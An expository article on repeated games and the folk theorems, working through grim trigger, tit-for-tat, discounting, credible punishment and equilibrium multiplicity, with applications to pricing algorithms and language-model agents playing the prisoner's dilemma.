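# Folk theorems and the equilibrium sets of repeated interaction among AI agents

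## What is a repeated game, and what makes a way of playing it stable?

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision again and again, and each can take account of what the others did before. Two petrol stations on one street that post a new price every morning are playing one. Even players who care only about themselves may pass up a choice that would benefit them today, because the others may react tomorrow in a way that hurts them. The best-known results, the folk theorems, show that almost any pattern of payoffs is therefore possible when players are patient. Economists developed the theory with people, firms and states in mind, but it now also applies to software that sets prices, bids in auctions and negotiates for its owners, and that may meet the same counterparts for months or years.

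### One round

Game theorists call the one-round game that the players repeat the stage game. It consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With one common choice of numbers the payoffs are as follows, the row player's first:

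| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Researchers also use these numbers to test large language models. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), for instance, the models play ten rounds against fixed programs or copies of themselves. The order of the payoffs makes the game a dilemma. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, write T for the temptation to defect alone (5 here), R for the reward of joint cooperation (3), P for the punishment of joint defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0), and require T > R > P > S. Theorists often also require 2R > T + S, so that two players who take turns exploiting each other do worse than two who always cooperate. Here 2R is 6 and T + S is 5.

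A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own. A single round of this game has exactly one, in which both players defect, because defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player therefore gets 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

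A price-setting duopoly, a market with two sellers, has a similar structure. The firms earn the most together if both charge the monopoly price, but either could then cut its price slightly and take most of the other's customers. In a single round, this temptation drives prices down to the competitive level of the stage game. Any price above that level is called supracompetitive. Charging a high price corresponds to cooperation, and undercutting corresponds to defection. The parallel is imperfect because a firm can choose from many prices, so it can undercut by a penny or start a price war, and because cooperation between the sellers harms their customers, who are not players in the game.

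### Histories, strategies and average payoffs

When a game repeats, players can react to earlier play. A history is the record of play before a given round. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's action after every possible history, including histories that could not occur if the player followed the rule. Machine-learning researchers call it a policy. The prisoner's dilemma has one history before the first round (the empty one), four before the second and sixteen before the third. A strategy for three rounds must therefore specify 21 actions. Each player has two actions to choose from, so there are 2²¹ such strategies, more than two million, and there are infinitely many if the game has no last round.

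To compare endless streams of payoffs, theorists weight them by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply a payoff that comes one round later. If a player earns u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, its discounted average payoff is

(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

The factor 1 − δ in front keeps the result in the units of the stage game, so a player who earns 3 in every round has an average of 3, whatever δ is. The average still depends on when payoffs arrive. If two players alternate between exploiting and being exploited, the one who starts with 5 averages 5/(1 + δ) and the other averages 5δ/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.9, these averages are about 2.63 and 2.37.

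### Which threats would be worth carrying out

The definition of Nash equilibrium carries over to the repeated game, but it is too lenient there. As *Notes for Economics 200c* (Ali, 2011) points out, Nash equilibria of dynamic games permit irrational behaviour off the path of play, that is, in situations that never arise if everyone follows their strategy. A player may therefore be deterred from deviating by a threat that would hurt the threatener as much as the target, because the threat never has to be carried out. The usual remedy is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, so that every threat would be worth carrying out.

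One such equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, no matter what has happened. Neither can gain by cooperating, because the other will defect anyway. This holds for every value of δ. More complex strategies look impossible to check directly, because there are infinitely many histories and a player could deviate from the plan in infinitely many ways at each one.

The one-shot deviation principle makes subgame-perfect equilibrium easier to check. It says that a set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no player can gain, after any history, by departing from its strategy once and then returning to it immediately. Ali's proof has two steps. First, suppose that some elaborate departure gains a player an amount ε. Because of discounting, everything after some distant round T is worth less than ε/2 today, so the changes made before T must already bring a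 gain. Second, there are finitely many of these changes, so they can be checked one at a time, starting with the last. If a change benefits the player at the point where it is made, it is a profitable single departure. If it does not, undoing it leaves the player no worse off, and the change before it can be checked in the same way. At least one change must benefit the player, because otherwise the whole departure could not have brought a gain.

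This argument depends on discounting. Suppose one person chooses a or b in every period forever, and receives 1 if she picks a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Always choosing b gives her 0 when she could get 1, yet switching to a in any single period doesn't improve her payoff.

The test quickly shows whether cooperation can last in the prisoner's dilemma. Under the strategy known as grim trigger, a player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Histories therefore fall into two classes, those with no defection and those with at least one.

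- Nobody has defected yet. Following the strategy is worth 3. Defecting once brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, an average of 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ. This is no more than 3 exactly when δ is at least 1/2.
- Someone has defected. Following the strategy is worth 1. Cooperating once brings 0 now and 1 afterwards, an average of δ, which is less than 1.

So grim trigger is a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ ≥ 1/2. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) gives this formula for an experiment in which people play against an AI. With that experiment's payoffs, the threshold is 0.35, well below its δ of 0.8.

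Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If both players use it and one defects once, they then take turns defecting, which is worth 5/(1 + δ) to the first defector. This is no better than continued cooperation once δ reaches 2/3, and from there on tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium. But if both players defect by accident, tit-for-tat has them defect forever, which is worth 1. A player who cooperated once instead would start an alternation worth 5δ/(1 + δ), which is 2 when δ = 2/3 and more above it. Forgiving is therefore better than continuing to punish, so tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect at any δ. Ali sets the proof as an exercise with slightly different numbers, where defecting alone gives 4 and the victim gets −1. In that version, when δ is between 1/4 and 1/3, defecting once and then returning to tit-for-tat is unprofitable, but defecting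 forever is profitable. Checking single departures only along the intended path is therefore not enough even to establish a Nash equilibrium.

Grim trigger and permanent defection are both equilibria above the threshold, with payoffs of 3 and 1 respectively, and the definitions don't determine which one players will follow. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude from laboratory data on people that most participants may not cooperate even when cooperation can be an equilibrium.

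### Three meanings of the discount factor

The meaning of the 1/2 threshold depends on what δ measures. δ can stand for three different things, and papers on AI agents readily switch between them.

In its oldest interpretation, δ reflects a preference for earlier money, which a firm has because it could invest the proceeds. If the firm can earn 5 per cent a year and resets its prices daily, its δ from one day to the next is about 0.9999. Nearly any business therefore easily meets the threshold. It would fall short only if a day's delay halved the value it placed on a payment.

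δ can also be the chance that the game continues after each round. If players do not mind waiting, the formula for expected payoffs is the same up to scale, and a δ of 1/2 now means that the game lasts two rounds on average. If players also prefer early money, the effective δ is the discount factor multiplied by the chance of another round. A firm that discounts by 0.99 a round and expects a 60 per cent chance of another round has an effective δ of about 0.59. Experimenters mostly treat δ as the chance of continuing, because they can control a random stopping rule but not how people feel about delay. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled such experiments and estimated how cooperation changes when the chance of another round rises from 0.105 to 0.895, in a prisoner's dilemma with a somewhat smaller temptation than the one above. In people's first repeated game, cooperation in the opening round rises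 only from 49 to 62 per cent, but in their fifteenth it rises from 20 to 81 per cent.

Equilibrium play also depends on what players know about when the game ends. If both know which round is the last, both defect in it, because their choices can no longer affect later play. Choices in the second-to-last round then cannot affect the last one, so both defect there too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Defection throughout is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested language models in games that all ran for 15 rounds, but the prompt showed only the current round number and gave no hint of when play would stop. The models cooperated in roughly nine choices out of ten, right through to round 15. If the prompt had stated the number of rounds, this would have clearly departed from equilibrium.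 Because it did not, conditional cooperation was consistent with equilibrium, provided that the models assigned a high enough probability to the game continuing.

People can play repeated games differently even when the games have the same formula. *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory* (Fréchette and Yuksel, 2016) compared four ways of implementing a repeated game with human participants, three of which separate the discount factor from the expected number of rounds. At the same discount rate, participants defected more and used grim trigger less when they expected a longer interaction. The standard theory does not account for this difference, and I know of no reason to assume that trained software won't show it too.

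The remaining meaning comes from machine learning. In reinforcement learning, where an algorithm improves its behaviour by trial and reward, the programmer sets a number, usually written γ, by which the algorithm multiplies its estimate of future reward. This number need not match the owner's interest rate or the odds that the market will still exist next week. Programmers choose it partly to make learning faster or steadier. If we read γ as a firm's preference for earlier profit, a value of 0.95 in software that reprices daily would mean that profit loses about half its value when delayed by two weeks. Once the programmer freezes the trained policy, γ is no longer used. The policy is then a fixed rule for setting prices, and whether that rule is a best response depends on the δ an analyst uses to value its results.

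Theoretical models of AI agents usually leave this aside and assign each agent a discount factor. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), for example, gives each agent its own private one. When discount factors differ, grim trigger is stable only if every player's δ reaches the threshold. If one player has a δ of 0.9 and the other 0.4, the less patient player averages 3.4 by defecting but only 3 by cooperating, so grim trigger does not sustain cooperation.

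### Who is the player?

With AI agents, the system that makes the moves is separate from the party that bears the result, so the players can no longer be taken as given. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, treat such cases as games with two layers, human principals and the machines that act for them. They distinguish problems of control, in which a machine fails to act as its principal would prefer, from problems of cooperation, in which the machines serve their principals faithfully but still work badly together. An equilibrium among the machines need not be one among the principals, so an analyst has to say whose payoffs are in the table.

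If the firm is the player, its payoffs are profits and its move is deciding whether to hand pricing over, rather than setting today's price. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) isolates that decision in an experiment. In one treatment, participants could outsource their pricing to an algorithm that began at the collusive price. When both sides did so, the market stayed at the monopoly price of 4. Judged by average profits, adopting the algorithm was the dominant choice. Firms that adopted it still had an incentive to undercut, but they had given up the ability to do so. When the algorithm only recommended prices and participants made the final decision, prices between two adopters averaged around 2.5. It was not obvious to participants that adopting was dominant, since 59.1 per cent of adopters who faced a human in the first repeated game of the outsourcing treatment earned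 less than the average in markets without an algorithm.

If the deployed policy is the player, its payoffs are whatever reward its programmer specified. Suppose two rival firms each train an agent on the difference between the firm's own profit and its rival's, which may seem a sensible measure of competitive success. In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both worth 0, and defecting against a cooperator is worth 5. A defector loses nothing from the mutual defection that follows, so grim trigger fails at every δ below 1. In money, the owners would still earn 3 each from mutual cooperation and 1 each from mutual defection.

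The player may also be the provider, the company whose model advises many clients at once. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Who Is Really Playing?*, using a theoretical model that they do not offer as a description of current deployments. Suppose one provider advises both sides of a prisoner's dilemma, its clients follow the advice, and it wants to maximise their total payoff. That total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if both defect, so the provider recommends cooperation even in a single round, where there can be no threat of later punishment. The provider can have the same incentive without advising everyone. If it has nine-tenths of the clients on each side and all other clients defect, its clients get 2.7 on average when it recommends cooperation and 1 when it recommends defection. The same reasoning would favour high prices from the first day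 in a duopoly if one vendor's software set prices for both sellers to maximise their combined profit.

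## Why can almost any payoff be sustained when a game is repeated?

Patient players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can earn 3 each under grim trigger or 1 each by always defecting. If they are patient enough, other equilibria yield 2 each, 4 to one player and about 1.5 to the other, and nearly every combination in between. The folk theorems identify which payoffs an equilibrium can yield, and their proofs show which threats sustain each one.

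### Which payoffs are possible

Two limits apply to every equilibrium, however patient the players are. First, a player's average payoff over the whole game is a weighted average of its payoffs in single rounds, so the players can reach only those combinations of payoffs that some mixture of the stage game's outcomes would yield. Theorists call a payoff vector (a list with one payoff for each player) feasible if some such mixture yields it. If we plot the row player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the column player's on the vertical axis, the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma are the points (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5). The feasible payoffs fill the four-sided figure with these corners, which has an area of 10.

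Players can reach a point inside the figure by taking turns between outcomes or by basing their choices on a random event that everyone sees, such as a coin toss before each round. To average 2 each, for example, they both cooperate after heads and both defect after tails. Most proofs assume a public coin because it keeps them short. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) notes that patient players don't need the coin in an infinitely repeated game, because they can get the same averages from a suitable rotation of outcomes.

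The other limit is a player's minmax value, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can to their behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates with probability p, defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, and cooperating earns less. This is lowest when the other player never cooperates, so the minmax value is 1. In some games the others have to randomise to hold a player to its minmax value. Suppose a player earns 1 for guessing which of an opponent's hands holds a coin. If the opponent always uses the left hand, the player can earn 1 every time, but if the opponent picks a hand at random, no method of guessing earns more than 1/2 on average.

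No equilibrium can give a player less than its minmax value, because the player could do better by switching to its best reply in every round. A payoff vector is individually rational if it gives every player at least its minmax value. In the prisoner's dilemma, this condition removes the two parts of the feasible set where a player gets less than 1. The remaining region has corners at (1, 1), (13/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 13/3) and an area of 20/3, which is two thirds of the feasible set. The row player's highest payoff in this region is 13/3, which it gets by defecting in two rounds out of three and cooperating in the third, while the column player always cooperates. The column player then earns 0, 0 and 3, an average of 1.

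### The theorem

Several game theorists suspected in the 1950s that players who met for long enough could cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that many agreements hold only because the parties value their future dealings more than what they would gain by cheating now. According to the background paper for Schelling and Robert Aumann's 2005 Nobel Prize, the folk theorem got its name because it began as folklore. Aumann gave the first precise and general proof in 1959, for players who do not discount future payoffs and care only about their long-run average.

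The version for players who discount is as follows:

> If a feasible payoff vector v gives every player strictly more than its minmax value, then there is a δ₀ below 1 such that, for every δ between δ₀ and 1, the repeated game has an equilibrium in which the players' average payoffs are exactly v.

The folk theorem holds for Nash equilibrium in every stage game with finitely many actions. For subgame-perfect equilibrium, it holds in every such game with two players, and in games with more players if their payoffs meet a further condition. Rasmusen (1992) attributes the theorem's many variants to different ways of defining "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium" precisely. As Abreu and colleagues remark, an equilibrium payoff must obviously be feasible and individually rational, but it is surprising that these two requirements are almost sufficient.

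The theorem fixes a payoff first, and the patience required depends on that payoff. Suppose the players toss a weighted coin before each round, cooperate on heads, defect on tails, and switch to permanent defection if anyone deviates. Call each player's average payoff x. A player who defects on heads gains 2 now but loses an average of x − 1 in every later round, so the arrangement is stable when δ is at least 2/(x + 1). This threshold is 1/2 for an average of 3 and 2/3 for an average of 2, but about 0.95 for 1.1 and 0.995 for 1.01. It rises because players lose less from punishment when the target payoff is closer to the minmax value. Less patient players can sustain some of these payoffs with a cleverer schedule, but the theorem does not provide a single δ₀ that works for all payoffs. It therefore does not determine which payoffs are sustainable for a player whose δ is 0.8.

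The statement also assumes that δ stays the same from round to round. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) gives an example in which δ starts near 1 and declines towards 1/2 without ever reaching it. Each player gets 2 from joint cooperation and 0 from joint defection, and a player who cooperates alone gets −3. If a player who defects alone gets 4, and δ declines slowly enough, every feasible and individually rational payoff is an equilibrium payoff. If that player gets 5 instead, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, no matter how slowly δ declines. The grim-trigger threshold (T − R)/(T − P) explains the difference. It is 1/2 in the first game, so δ always stays above it, but 3/5 in the second, so δ eventually drops below it. Cooperation then fails in the distant rounds, which makes it fail in all the earlier ones too, even though the game has no last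 round.

### Punishing for ever

In the oldest proof, the players follow a path of play that yields v. If one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its minmax value forever, which is the harshest threat available. If several depart at once, everyone ignores it, because Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by deviating alone.

Let b be the most that a player can earn in a single round, v its payoff in each round on the path, and m its minmax value. A departure brings at most b once and m in every later round. The player therefore has no reason to depart if

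v ≥ (1 − δ)b + δm, that is, if δ ≥ (b − v)/(b − m).

Because v is greater than m, the fraction is less than 1, and sufficiently patient players meet the condition. For joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the fraction is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2, the same threshold found earlier for grim trigger. If good and bad rounds alternate on the path, a player's prospects vary from round to round and the threshold changes, but it remains true that a single round's gain cannot outweigh a loss in every later round once δ is close enough to 1.

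In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat is also worth carrying out, because defecting is the best reply to a defector. In other games punishing can be painful. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, analyse a game in which each player chooses between what we can call a mild action and a harsh one:

| | Other is mild | Other is harsh |
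|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Harsh | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

The harsh action holds the other player to its minmax value of 0, but the player who uses it gets −2 if the other responds sensibly. Threatening to be harsh forever might deter a departure. But once a departure has happened, the player who made the threat would do better to drop it, because being mild earns her at least 0 in every round. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one.

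### Falling back on a one-round equilibrium

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a weaker threat that is always credible. After any departure, the players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Nobody can gain in any round by leaving that equilibrium, and leaving it doesn't change later play, so carrying out the threat is itself an equilibrium. The condition on δ is the same as before, with m replaced by e, the player's payoff in the stage-game equilibrium. Patient players can therefore sustain any feasible payoff vector that gives everyone more than some equilibrium of the stage game does.

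In several well-known games, Friedman's result already covers every payoff in the region described above. One is the prisoner's dilemma, where permanent defection gives both players exactly their minmax value. The same is true when identical firms post prices for the same product and all customers buy from the cheapest. In a single round, competition drives the price down to cost and profits to zero, and no firm can be forced below zero. The Nobel Prize paper derives how patient n such firms must be to keep the price at the monopoly level. Each firm earns 1/n of the monopoly profit in every round, but by undercutting slightly it could take the whole profit once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is stable if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two firms and 0.9 for ten.

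Friedman's threat is too weak in games whose one-round equilibrium gives the players high payoffs. Suppose two firms choose quantities, the price is 12 minus their combined output, and production is free. In the one-round equilibrium, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm instead produces 6 and the other 3, they earn 18 and 9. Threatening to return to the one-round equilibrium would not deter the smaller firm from expanding, because it would earn 16 there instead of 9. Its rival could, however, hold its profit to zero, its minmax value, by producing 12, which drives the price to zero. Fudenberg and Maskin give this kind of outcome, in which one firm leads and the other accommodates it, as one that Friedman's theorem does not cover. The theorem adds nothing in the game with mild and harsh actions, because the only one-round equilibrium is for both players to be mild, which earns them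 1 each, and no feasible payoff gives either of them more.

### Making harsh punishments credible

To reach the remaining payoffs, players must be willing to punish even when doing so lowers their own payoff. Aumann and Lloyd Shapley in 1976, and Ariel Rubinstein independently, found strategies that achieve this when players do not discount future payoffs. In *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion* (Rubinstein, 1979), players punish a deviator for just long enough to wipe out its gain, then return to the original path. The number of punishment rounds is the largest possible gain divided by the loss per round of punishment, rounded down, plus one. A player who fails to take part in a punishment is punished next, for long enough to make that failure unprofitable, and so on.

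Fudenberg and Maskin use their mild-and-harsh game to show why this breaks down when players discount. Suppose the target is an average of 1/2 each, reached with a weighted coin that tells both players to be mild three times out of four and harsh otherwise. They could get 1 each, but the theorem must cover this target too because it is above the minmax value. A player who is mild when the coin says harsh gains 1. Each round of punishment then gives that player 0 instead of 1/2, so without discounting the punishment must last 3 rounds. The punisher gets −2 in each of those rounds, while refusing would earn her 1 at once. To deter her from refusing, the threatened punishment against her must last 17 rounds. Making that threat credible requires a further threat of 87 rounds, and the lengths keep growing about fivefold at each step.

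Players who do not discount can keep lengthening punishments like this indefinitely. With discounting, distant rounds carry so little weight that even an endless punishment reduces a player's total payoff by only a limited amount. If δ is 0.99 in this example, the same calculation gives punishments of 3, 18 and 187 rounds. After that, no punishment is long enough to make players carry out the 187-round one, so the earlier threats that depend on it fail too. Raising δ allows only a few more steps before the same thing happens.

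In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, both players punish each other after any departure from the target path. For a fixed number of rounds, each takes the action that holds the other to its minmax value, and then they return to the target path. If either player departs during the punishment, it starts again. Both have a reason to complete it because that is the quickest way back to the better payoffs.

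In the mild-and-harsh game, one round of punishment is enough. Suppose the punishment is for both players to be harsh once. A player who complies gets −1 now and averages 1/2 from then on. A player who is mild instead gets 0 now, −1 in the next round when the punishment is carried out, and an average of 1/2 after that. Complying is therefore better by −1 + 1.5δ, which is at least zero when δ is at least 2/3. The same calculation applies to a player who is tempted to be mild when the coin toss selects harsh on the target path. One round of mutual punishment thus works for any δ from 2/3 upwards, whereas the chain of ever longer punishments failed even at 0.99, because the mutual punishment does not depend on earlier offences. Fudenberg and Maskin took this idea from earlier work by Abreu, who had shown that players who discount never need a more complicated kind of punishment.

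Credible threats can therefore sustain nearly every payoff that empty ones can, if the players are patient enough. At a given δ, though, the two sets of payoffs can differ. According to the Nobel Prize paper, Aumann and Shapley already observed that requiring threats to be credible may shrink the set considerably when players discount. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) gives conditions under which the two sets become identical at some δ below 1, rather than only in the limit as δ approaches 1.

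### Three or more players

Mutual punishment may be impossible with three players. The actions with which A and B hold down C need not be the ones with which B and C hold down A, and B can only take one action at a time. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore punish one player at a time and reward the others for doing it. Their strategies have three phases:

- Everyone follows the target path until some player j departs from it.
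- The others hold j to its minmax value for a fixed number of rounds, N.
- Everyone then moves to a permanent path on which j earns less than its original target. Each of the others earns a small bonus compared with what it would earn there if it had been the offender itself.

If any player departs from the second or third phase, the punishment starts again with that player as its target.

To choose N, let b again be the most that j can earn in one round, m its minmax value and w its payoff on the final path. Ignore discounting for a moment. By departing from the final path, j would earn b once and then m for N rounds. By staying on it, j would earn w in each of those N + 1 rounds. Measured from the minmax value, staying is better if

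(N + 1)(w − m) > b − m.

Suppose b is 4 above the minmax value and w is 2 above it. Then N + 1 must be more than 2, so two rounds of punishment are enough. If w is only 1/2 above the minmax value, N + 1 must be more than 8, so the punishment lasts eight rounds. We fix the length first and then choose δ close enough to 1 that discounting over N + 1 rounds does not reverse the comparison. δ must be above about 0.62 for the two-round punishment and 0.97 for the eight-round one. A player whom this punishment deters from leaving the final path has even less reason to leave the original one, where it earns more.

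While j is being punished, it is already making its best reply, so switching to another action would gain it nothing and only prolong the punishment. The punishers may suffer too, but for at most N rounds, while their bonus lasts forever. A bonus of 0.1 per round has a present value of about 10 if δ is 0.99, and about 100 if δ is 0.999. The loss from N rounds of punishing does not grow in this way, so the bonus outweighs it when δ is high enough.

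Abreu and colleagues later replaced the fixed length with a random one, so the players don't have to count rounds. After each round of punishment, the players continue it with probability q and otherwise move to the final path. The punishment lasts 1/(1 − q) rounds on average, and it deters under the same condition as above, with this average in place of N.

Another difficulty arises if the punishers have to randomise, as in the game with the hidden coin. The other players can see which action a punisher took but not the probabilities behind it, so she could always choose the action with the higher immediate payoff for her. Fudenberg and Maskin remove this temptation by adjusting the final path so that whatever she gained by happening to choose that action is subtracted from her later bonus. She is then indifferent between the actions and willing to choose them with the right probabilities.

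### When the players cannot be told apart

The bonus depends on rewarding the punishers without also rewarding the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin ensure this is possible by assuming that the feasible set has as many dimensions as there are players. With three players, the set must be a solid rather than a flat surface or a line, so that from any interior point each player's payoff can rise or fall without changing the others'.

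They use a game in which three players have identical payoffs to show that some such condition is necessary. Each player chooses one of two actions, and all three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, so the minmax value is 0. If the folk theorem applied, there would be equilibria with average payoffs as close to 0 as we like. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4 for any δ below 1.

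To prove this, suppose each player chooses the first action with some probability. At least two of the three probabilities must lie on the same side of 1/2 (or on it), so two players each choose the same action with probability at least 1/2. If the remaining player takes that action for certain, all three choices match with probability at least 1/4. So whatever the players are supposed to do in a given round, at least one of them can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/4 in it. Let a be the lowest average payoff that any subgame-perfect equilibrium yields (or comes arbitrarily close to). The player who can secure 1/4 today will get at least a on average afterwards, so deviating gives it at least (1 − δ)/4 + δa. No such equilibrium can give it less, so a is at least (1 − δ)/4 + δa, which implies that a is at least 1/4.

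Any punishment here hurts all three players equally, so there is no bonus to offer the punishers. Without discounting, the result of Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein applies, so payoffs close to 0 are sustainable. The set of equilibrium payoffs therefore changes abruptly when δ reaches 1, and treating very patient players as infinitely patient would give the wrong answer.

Abreu and colleagues found that the folk theorem holds under a weaker condition than the one Fudenberg and Maskin assumed. It is enough that no two players have equivalent utilities. Two players' utilities are equivalent if multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other's. Suppose two players always divide a fixed sum while a third player's payoff varies independently. The first two payoffs determine each other, so the feasible set is flat and the original condition fails. But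 the two players who share the sum have opposite interests, so their utilities are not equivalent. The weaker condition therefore holds, and the folk theorem applies.

Almost any payoff can be sustained because an equilibrium only has to deter one player at a time. To deter a player, the final path that follows its own punishment must be worse for it than the final paths that follow the other players' punishments. Abreu and colleagues construct these paths by averaging a list of feasible payoff vectors that includes, for every pair of players, vectors that the two rank differently. For each player, they order the list from that player's worst vector to its best and put the heaviest weights on the worst. Because every player's average uses the same weights in a different order, each player gets less from its own average than from any other player's. They also correct a small error in Fudenberg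 and Maskin's construction, which does not work for target payoffs on the lower edge of the feasible set.

Their condition is nearly the weakest possible. They prove that the folk theorem cannot hold without it in any game where no two players can be held to their lowest attainable payoffs at the same time. The condition is unnecessary when all players can be held to those payoffs at once, because mutual punishment then works, which is why two-player games never needed it.

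Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, covered the remaining games by changing the lower limit on payoffs instead of excluding them. As Benoît and Krishna explain, if several players have equivalent utilities, any of them can protect the group's interest by deviating, so the others have to guard against the most effective deviation by any member. A player's effective minmax value is the lowest payoff to which it can be held under this stricter test. In the game with identical payoffs, it is 1/4, which the players get if they all choose at random. Wen proved that no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives any player less than its effective minmax value, and that patient players can sustain every feasible payoff vector that gives everyone more. If no two players have equivalent utilities, the effective minmax value equals the ordinary one. Wen's *A Folk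 Theorem for Repeated Sequential Games* (2002) extended the theorem to stage games in which the players need not move simultaneously.

### An equilibrium in which one player exploits the other

Economists often cite the folk theorem to explain how selfish players can cooperate, but the proofs don't require the outcome to be fair or efficient. The threat of permanent defection that sustains joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can also sustain exploitation.

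Suppose that in odd rounds the row player defects and the column player cooperates, and that in even rounds both cooperate. If anyone departs from this pattern, both defect for ever. The row player earns 5, 3, 5, 3 and so on, while the column player earns 0, 3, 0, 3. Their discounted averages are

(5 + 3δ)/(1 + δ) for the row player and 3δ/(1 + δ) for the column player.

At a δ of 0.9 these are about 4.05 and 1.42, and as δ approaches 1 they approach 4 and 1.5.

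The one-shot deviation principle means we only need to check departures in a single round, and none of these raises a player's payoff once permanent defection has begun. The intended path of play has two kinds of round.

In an exploitative round, the row player is already playing the action with the highest immediate payoff, so deviating would only end the arrangement. The column player gets 0 but could defect and get 1 in that round and every later one. Cooperating is at least as good for the column player if 3δ/(1 + δ) ≥ 1, which holds when δ ≥ 1/2.

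In a cooperative round, either player could take 5 and then get 1 in every later round, for an average of 5 − 4δ. Keeping to the pattern gives the row player an average of (3 + 5δ)/(1 + δ), which is enough to deter this if δ is at least about 0.37. The column player gets 0 in the next round, so keeping to the pattern gives it an average of only 3/(1 + δ). That is enough only if 4δ² − δ − 2 ≥ 0, which requires a δ of at least (1 + √33)/8, or about 0.843.

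So the pattern is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for every δ from about 0.84 upwards. The cooperative rounds set this threshold, because the exploited player is more tempted to defect in them than in the exploitative rounds. It gains the most by defecting then, and gives up just one good round before the next bad one.

An observer who saw only the column player's moves would see unbroken cooperation. The column player accepts this arrangement because refusing would reduce its average payoff from about 1.5 to 1, and it can't get better terms by changing only its own strategy. Players who are patient enough can also sustain a more unequal outcome, in which the row player defects in three rounds out of five and the averages approach 4.2 for the row player and 1.2 for the column player.

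Equilibria can also be bad for everyone. Players could use the weighted coin described earlier to cooperate in only one round out of ten, for an average of 1.2 each. This is stable when δ is about 0.91 or higher, because neither player can then gain by cooperating more or less often. Permanent defection is even worse for both players, and it is stable at every δ.

Requiring stability against groups as well as single players rules out some of these outcomes, but not all. Aumann's original theorem of 1959 concerns what he called strong equilibria, in which no group of players can change its strategies together in a way that benefits all its members. Permanent defection is not a strong equilibrium, because both players would gain by switching to joint cooperation. But exploitative payoffs such as (4, 1.5) remain possible. This point lies on the line between (3, 3) and (5, 0), which is part of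 the upper edge of the feasible set, so no alternative is better for both players. Moving to joint cooperation, for example, would reduce the row player's payoff from 4 to 3.

### Sustainable outcomes and likely ones

The theorem establishes what patient players can sustain, without determining what they will do. Because it concerns averages over the whole game, it restricts behaviour in any limited stretch of play even less. Suppose the row player exploits the column player for 100 rounds, then both cooperate for ever, and any departure leads to permanent defection. At the start, the column player's discounted average payoff is 3δ¹⁰⁰. If δ is 0.99, this is about 1.10, more than the 1 it would get by refusing. A hundred rounds of one-sided exploitation are therefore consistent with equilibrium at that δ, as are a hundred rounds of joint cooperation or joint defection.

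The theory is still informative, because the thresholds in the proofs depend on features of a situation that people can often observe, and they show which changes make an outcome harder to sustain. For example, sustaining the monopoly price requires a higher δ with ten firms than with two. The Nobel Prize paper lists other circumstances that weaken cooperation, including infrequent meetings, a high chance that the relationship will end, and delays before players learn what the others have done. But the thresholds only determine whether a particular equilibrium exists. If cooperation, exploitation and permanent defection are all equilibria, the thresholds give no reason to expect one rather than another.

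Something other than payoffs has to determine which equilibrium people play. To study how people coordinate when they cannot communicate, Schelling gave his students and colleagues problems with many equally good solutions. In one, two people each name a positive whole number and win a prize only if they name the same one. Matching on any number is an equilibrium, and all of these equilibria pay the same, yet most people choose 1, which stands out because it is the smallest.

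## Why can the equilibria of a repeated game not be listed?

Suppose the two people in Schelling's problem may name only whole numbers from 1 to 10, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. This one-round game has 1,023 Nash equilibria. In ten of them, both players name the same number with certainty. In the others, both pick at random from the same group of numbers, with equal probabilities. If the group is 3, 7 and 8, a player who names any of these wins one time in three and a player who names any other number always loses, so neither can gain by changing. Ten numbers form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 groups, counting those with a single member, and each group gives one equilibrium.

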